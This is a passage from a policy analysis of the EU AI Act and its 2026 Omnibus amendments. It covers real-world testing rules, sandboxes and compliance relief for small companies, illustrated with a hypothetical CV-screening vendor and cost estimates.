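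Approval by silence raises a similar worry for ordinary tests, because an understaffed authority could let a risky plan through unread. But a small company cannot keep a customer waiting indefinitely, and the authority can still inspect or stop the test later. Thirty days is a short time to review a plan that involves several employers and thousands of applicants. Governments that doubt their authority can review such plans in time would do better to rule out approval by silence.

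Voss also wanted some systems to reach the market before they fully complied, which appears to be the aim of amendment 2299. The Act's testing rules contain nothing like this, since Articles 57 and 60 both deal with the period before a system goes on sale. The closest provision is Article 46, which lets authorities authorise a system before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The Commission had proposed that exception in 2021. A recruitment tool would be unlikely to qualify for it.

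### The CV-screening trial by both routes

The company finds an employer that is willing to try the tool on live vacancies. The two routes would differ as follows:

| | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Sandbox authority agrees to a plan, after up to three months to answer the application | Market surveillance authority has 30 days, and silence normally counts as approval |
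| Duration | Authority can waive the six-month limit | Six months, plus six with notice and reasons |
| Guidance | Authority advises during the trial | None guaranteed |
| Fines under the AI Act | None if the company follows the plan and guidance in good faith | No equivalent protection |
| Applicants' consent | Required | Required |
| Liability for damage | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Result | Exit report | Company notifies the authority of the outcome |

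Article 76 of the Act requires authorities to check that tests inside a sandbox also comply with Article 60, but allows them to waive the time limit and the specific condition on protecting vulnerable groups. Waiving the protection condition is harder to justify than waiving the time limit, although the authority must still agree safeguards with the company.

The time limit could matter a great deal for a small vendor. Suppose its tool shortlists 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of equally qualified women. The company would need about 900 applicants of each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the employer receives 200 applications a month and three quarters of the applicants consent, the company gets 150 usable cases a month. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, it would have 900 cases after six months and would reach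 the necessary 1,800 only at the end of the extension.

Consent is the more difficult problem, because applicants who want the job may not believe they can refuse without hurting their chances, even if the company assures them of this on the consent form. Those who expect discrimination may also be the most likely to refuse, which would make the sample for the company's bias test unrepresentative.

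The company can solve most of this by having the recruiter choose candidates without seeing the tool's ranking or knowing who consented, then comparing the two lists. Refusing consent then doesn't affect anyone's chances, and there is no decision to reverse. A reversal would do little for a rejected applicant once someone else has the job. But such a trial cannot show whether recruiters would trust a bad ranking too readily, which is one of the main risks of using the tool. To study that, the company would have to show some recruiters the rankings and have a second recruiter review every rejection before the employer fills the post.

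Testing outside a sandbox is faster for a company that mainly wants to know whether its model works, and it does not depend on winning a sandbox place. The sandbox makes more sense if the company is unsure what the Act requires or needs a longer trial.

### Testing AI in regulated products

Until 2026, Article 60 applied only to Annex III systems such as the recruitment tool. The Omnibus extended it to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), which prints the Commission's text beside Parliament's amendments, shows that the Commission had already proposed extending real-world testing to Annex I products. On the available evidence, the idea therefore cannot be credited to the EPP Group, even though Kokalari co-led the file.

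The extension leaves other EU and national rules on product testing in place, according to the recitals published by the European Union. A company testing an AI diagnostic device under Article 60 of the Act may therefore also need to satisfy the rules on clinical studies.

Vehicles, aircraft and other products in Section B come under the new Article 60a. Member states can decide whether to allow tests. Those that do must adopt a framework, alone or jointly, and notify the Commission before putting it into practice. The provider and the authority must agree on a testing plan, and the authority's silence does not count as agreement. Most of the Article 60 safeguards also apply, including the time limit, consent, oversight and liability.

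The list of safeguards that carry over omits registration in the EU database and the requirement that results be reversible. Omitting reversibility is understandable, since nobody can reverse a car's braking, but it removes a protection where a mistake can cause physical injury. Consent is a poor substitute on a public road. The Act defines a test subject as someone who participates in the test, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter VI*. That clearly covers a passenger who signs up for a ride, but probably not a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car. The pedestrian has to rely on the framework's general duty to ensure a high level of protection and on the country's road safety rules.

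Article 60a may also conflict with those product rules. Tests must comply with the rules, but the rules may not prevent the application of the article "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". A manufacturer could read this as permission to depart from a product rule that blocks a trial, while a transport authority could read it much more narrowly. National frameworks will have to settle the question, and a carmaker testing in several countries could face different answers unless their governments adopt a joint one.

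## Lighter duties for small companies

A government can lighten a small company's duties in three ways: it can help the company meet them, for example with free advice; let the company meet them in a simpler way, such as on a shorter form; or exempt the company altogether. EPP members have asked for all three, but the AI Act mostly offers the first two. It does not exempt small providers from any high-risk requirement. The closest it comes to an exemption is a lower cap on fines for small companies.

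The Digital Omnibus extended some of these measures to small mid-caps, but not all of them:

| Measure | Kind of relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access to national sandboxes (Article 62) | Help | Yes | No |
| Priority access to the AI Office's sandbox (Article 57) | Help | Yes | Yes |
| Lower conformity assessment fees (Article 62) | Help | Yes | No |
| Shorter form for technical documentation (Article 11) | Simpler way | Yes | Yes |
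| Simplified quality management (Article 63) | Simpler way | Yes, if independent | No |
| Lower limit on fines for breaking high-risk duties (Article 99) | Partial exemption from the penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Lower limit on fines for banned uses of AI (Article 99) | Partial exemption from the penalty | Yes | No |

### Help with compliance

Under Article 62, member states must give SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU priority access to sandboxes, although others can still apply. Member states must also organise training on the Act, run channels for advice and help SMEs take part in writing technical standards. Conformity assessment fees must be lower for smaller companies. The AI Office must run an information website and provide templates when the AI Board asks for them.

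Much of this was in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which offered "small-scale providers" priority access, information, advice and lower fees. Maydell's draft for the European Parliament replaced that term with "SMEs". This extended the measures to medium-sized companies, because a small-scale provider had fewer than 50 staff and an SME can have up to 249. Her amendment on priority access did not require a company to be established in the EU.

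Maydell also wanted small companies to help set standards. She argued that standards bodies underrepresent small companies, so they are more likely to write standards those companies cannot follow. That is a serious problem when following a standard is the easiest way to comply. An eight-person company can hardly send someone to committee meetings for several years, so a trade association would probably have to represent it.

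She also asked member states to direct existing funding towards compliance, and the Commission to assess SMEs' certification and compliance costs regularly. The final Act mentions regular cost assessments only in a recital, which does not bind the Commission. A binding duty would have cost little and produced evidence that is still missing from the debate about small companies.

Voss went further in amendments 2374 to 2386, which sought subsidised or waived fees, tax breaks and less reporting. Waived fees would help a medical device maker that needs a notified body, but not the CV-screening company, which assesses its own tool. The AI Act could not easily have imposed tax breaks, because the treaty article it mainly rests on excludes tax measures. Removing duplicate reporting is harmless, but reducing the reporting of serious incidents would be a mistake, since authorities may have no other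 way to learn that a small company's product has hurt someone.

### Simpler ways to meet the same duty

Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows how a high-risk system works and how it meets the Act's requirements. SMEs can provide this information on a simplified form, which the Commission must create and notified bodies must accept. The form may allow shorter answers but must still cover the same subjects.

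Maydell had proposed letting SMEs submit "any equivalent documentation meeting the same objectives", so they could have reused documents they already had. However, each company would have needed its national authority's approval, and the 27 authorities could have disagreed about what was equivalent. A standard form is better for a company without lawyers, if it is ready in time.

The law sets no deadline for the form. In his 2024 paper, Voss asked the Commission to publish the SME templates and the guidelines on quality management at least six months before the relevant duties began. For Annex III systems, that would now mean by 2 June 2027. The Omnibus does set a deadline of 2 September 2027 for the template for monitoring a system after its sale, only three months before the duties start.

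Article 17 lists thirteen things that a provider's written quality management procedures must cover, from design control and testing to staff responsibilities. As adopted in 2024, Article 63 let microenterprises deal with some of them in a simplified way. According to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 63*, they must still meet the Act's other requirements, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and incident reporting.

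That leaves limited room to simplify, because several of the thirteen items repeat those other requirements. The CV-screening company could probably write one short document on who approves changes to the model and where the company keeps its records, instead of a manual for each department. It would still have to test the tool for bias. How much work it saves will depend on the Commission's guidelines, for which the law also sets no deadline.

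In the Omnibus, the European Union extended Article 63 from microenterprises to all SMEs, which raised the limit from 9 employees to 249. It did not include small mid-caps, which can rely only on the general rule in Article 17 that quality management should be proportionate to a provider's size.

An SME also loses the Article 63 simplification if it has a "partner" or "linked" enterprise. A partner is usually another company that holds at least 25 per cent of the SME, though venture capital funds and some other investors can hold up to half without counting as partners. If a software group bought 30 per cent of the CV-screening company, the company might remain an SME for the documentation form and the limit on fines but would lose the simplification. The condition prevents large groups from placing risky products in small subsidiaries, but it seems too strict when a minority shareholder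 does not control the company.

A more ambitious proposal, the sixth of Voss's ten steps, was for the Commission to develop a tool that companies could use to check their own compliance. A good result would give SMEs a presumption of conformity. He wanted to spare them "expensive third party auditing or certification".

For most Annex III systems the Act already allows this, so the main benefit would be the presumption. But a self-check relies on the company's own answers, so a provider that wrongly believes its training data is representative would still receive the presumption. Harmonised standards carry the same legal effect, but they set out what the provider must do. Voss's first step, faster work on those standards, is therefore the better proposal. He expected them to "massively reduce" compliance costs, and they would help companies of every size. A self-check tool without the presumption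 would still be useful as guidance.

### The lower limit on fines

For most breaches of the high-risk duties, Article 99 limits fines to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies and the lower to SMEs. With turnover T, the limits are:

- for an SME, min(€15 million, 0.03 × T)
- for a large company, max(€15 million, 0.03 × T)

The CV-screening company has a turnover of 1.5 million euros, so it can be fined at most 45,000 euros. A subsidiary with the same turnover that belongs to a large group would not be an SME, so it could be fined up to 15 million euros for the same breach, more than 300 times as much. These are maximums, and authorities must consider the seriousness of the breach and the company's size when they set the fine.

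Maydell's draft did not contain this rule. She asked for penalties that took account of a company's size and turnover, which the Commission's proposal had already partly provided for. The rule more likely came from the Council's position of December 2022, which included lower percentage limits for SMEs.

Her draft would have given SMEs that provided incomplete information to an authority a month to supply the missing documents before the authority could fine them. This is reasonable for a company that has overlooked an annex, but it would also have let a company withhold damaging test results for a month without risking a fine. The Act contains no such grace period, although an authority can take an honest mistake into account.

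Other EPP requests on fines had little to do with small companies. Maydell wanted to move breaches of the data quality rules from the highest category of fines to the one below, for companies of any size. Tomas Tobé, a Swedish EPP member, sought much lower fines for all companies. In euros, the largest companies would gain most from such a cut, because their maximum fines are highest.

In his tenth step, Voss asked the Commission to suspend fines, and to encourage member states to do the same, until it had completed the other nine steps and companies had enough legal certainty. It is unfair to fine a company for misreading a rule that nobody has explained. But the other nine steps included a larger budget for digital programmes and better salaries at the AI Office, which companies don't need in order to obey the law. The suspension could therefore have lasted for years, and it would have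 covered deliberate breaches as well as honest mistakes. The delay of the high-risk duties addresses the same uncertainty and has a fixed end.

### What compliance costs

Maydell supported her request for cost reviews with figures from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. Some of the numbers in her justification have misplaced zeros, but the intended sums are clear:

| Cost | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
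|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000 | €7,000 |
| Conformity assessment | €3,500 | €7,500 |
| Total | €9,500 | €14,500 |

The Commission's lower estimate for checking conformity was 3,000 euros, so the total should have started at 9,000. More importantly, the Commission's figures were for one average high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros, not for a whole company. They also left out the 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year that the Commission expected users to spend on human oversight. For the CV-screening tool, the employers would pay for that.

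The largest omission is quality management. The study behind the impact assessment, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, put the cost of setting up a new quality management system at 193,000 to 330,000 euros, plus 71,400 euros a year to maintain it. Setting up the system would take between 13 and 22 per cent of the CV-screening company's annual turnover, compared with at most 1 per cent for Maydell's total.

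The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, reached a similar figure later in 2021. It estimated that one high-risk system could cost an SME with 10 million euros in turnover up to 400,000 euros. That is close to the upper cost of setting up a quality management system plus a year's maintenance, so it is a worst case for a company without one. A medical device maker already needs one under other EU law and would only have to extend it.

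All these estimates are old and apply to a draft of the law. The recitals of the Omnibus describe the burden as "heavier than expected" but give no figure. Nobody can yet measure the real cost, because the high-risk duties have not taken effect.

Even so, by these estimates, simplified quality management could be the most valuable relief for a small company. If it halved maintenance costs, the CV-screening company would save about 36,000 euros a year. A shorter documentation form could hardly save as much, since Maydell's figure for meeting all the technical requirements was only 7,000 euros.

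The limit on fines also has a weakness. Maintaining full quality management would cost the company 71,400 euros a year, but the highest fine for doing without it is 45,000 euros, so a dishonest provider might decide to take the risk. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw its product, which is a much greater threat to a company with only one. The lower limit is therefore safe only if inspectors are willing to use that power.

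### Small mid-caps

Before 2026, a company that outgrew the SME definition faced a much higher limit on fines, even if its finances had barely changed. An SME with a turnover of 50 million euros could be fined at most 1.5 million euros for breaking a high-risk duty. Once it was too large to be an SME, the limit was 15 million.

The Omnibus removed that jump. A small mid-cap with 100 million euros in turnover now faces a limit of 3 million euros, and one with 150 million faces 4.5 million. The limit rises to 15 million euros only when a company outgrows the small mid-cap definition as well, and the increase is then about threefold instead of tenfold.

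The European Union kept the old rule for banned uses of AI, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to manipulate them. Fines for these uses can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover, and only SMEs get the lower of the two. This distinction is sensible because a company with several hundred employees can be expected to know which uses are illegal, and avoiding them does not require an expensive management system.

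The Commission wrote in its recital that the Act's measures for small providers "should be extended" to small mid-caps. In its position of March 2026, the European Parliament added "where appropriate" and a reference to safeguarding the level of protection. The final recital keeps both additions, which came from Parliament as a whole, not from the EPP Group alone. They fit the outcome, in which small mid-caps get the documentation form and most of the protection from high fines, but not the measures in Article 62 or Article 63.

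The 2024 Act called for a new documentation form designed for small companies and microenterprises. Because of the extension, the same form must now suit both the CV-screening company, with its eight employees, and a manufacturer with 700. If the Commission writes it for the manufacturer, the smallest companies will lose much of the benefit.

### Company size and risk

The main objection to lighter duties for small companies is that harm depends on how people use a system, not on the size of the company that made it. If the CV-screening company sold its tool to 50 employers with 2,000 applicants a year each, the tool would affect 100,000 people a year. A large company's internal recruitment tool might affect far fewer.

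In her draft for the European Parliament, Maydell wrote that "we need to hold even smaller players accountable for high-risk AI", and she wanted to classify systems by their application. In recruitment, for example, she argued that a tool that screens CVs against very generic job requirements is less risky than one that makes the final hiring decision. Her amended text still listed CV screening as high-risk, but only for systems whose sole purpose was recruitment. That could have let a general AI office assistant rank candidates without meeting the duties for high-risk systems.

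The objection is weak when applied to help with compliance. Training and advice can make a small company's product safer, and if they fail, the public loses some money. A simpler form is also acceptable as long as an inspector can still find out what went wrong. The lower cap on fines is harder to defend because it weakens the incentive to prevent harm. The best argument for it is that a fine of 15 million euros is many times what it would take to bankrupt the CV-screening company, so most of that amount would add no deterrence.

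Size-based relief also means less as more companies qualify, and it is no longer an exception when nearly all of them do. The European Parliament put SMEs at 99.8 per cent of all companies in the EU, and the Omnibus extended relief to the next size category. If lawmakers think quality management under Article 17 is too demanding for a company with 240 employees, they should ask whether it is well designed for one with 800.

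The Omnibus already did something similar with AI literacy, the duty to make sure that staff understand the AI systems they work with. Its recitals mention the burden on smaller companies especially, but the new Article 4 relaxes the duty for everyone. Providers and users must take measures to support their staff's knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission had wanted to replace the duty with encouragement from governments, but the European Parliament kept a duty on companies.

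The cost estimates partly support the complaint by the ECR Group and Raposo that the Omnibus changed too little. If Article 63 cut the cost of setting up quality management by a quarter, the CV-screening company would still spend at least 145,000 euros, almost a tenth of its turnover. But the company could save much more only by dropping some of the procedures, and the critics would then have to specify which ones job applicants don't need.

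The Greens and The Left had a good case against reopening the Act for the smallest companies, since the 2024 text already entitled microenterprises to the documentation form, simplified quality management, lower fees and the lower limit on fines. Those companies still lacked the form itself and the guidelines, but the Commission could have produced both without a new law. Medium-sized companies and small mid-caps needed an amendment to get more relief. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) describes the same split over the EU's wider deregulation drive, which industry finds too slow and digital-rights groups think goes too far.

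Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member, has instead proposed shifting duties towards the largest models, which would help small companies that build on them. The CV-screening company cannot inspect the training data of a model it buys from a large developer, while the developer can document that data once for thousands of customers. But the developer does not know how each customer will rank candidates, so the company would still have to test its own tool.

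Maydell's 2022 draft took nearly the opposite approach. It would have kept general-purpose systems outside the Act until a company gave them a specific purpose, and that company would have become the provider, with all the duties. Under her amendment, the original developers were to help with technical expertise, but she wrote in her justification that she did not want to make this exchange mandatory. A small company would have had to negotiate for information with a much larger supplier.

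The Omnibus moves a little towards Schwab's position. The Act already required the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Union has now made a breach of that duty punishable with a fine. A large developer that refuses to cooperate faces a maximum fine of at least 15 million euros, while the CV-screening company, which has the same duty, faces a maximum of 45,000 euros. The new penalty may help the company more than a shorter form would, but a developer can still avoid the duty by refusing to sell its model for recruitment.
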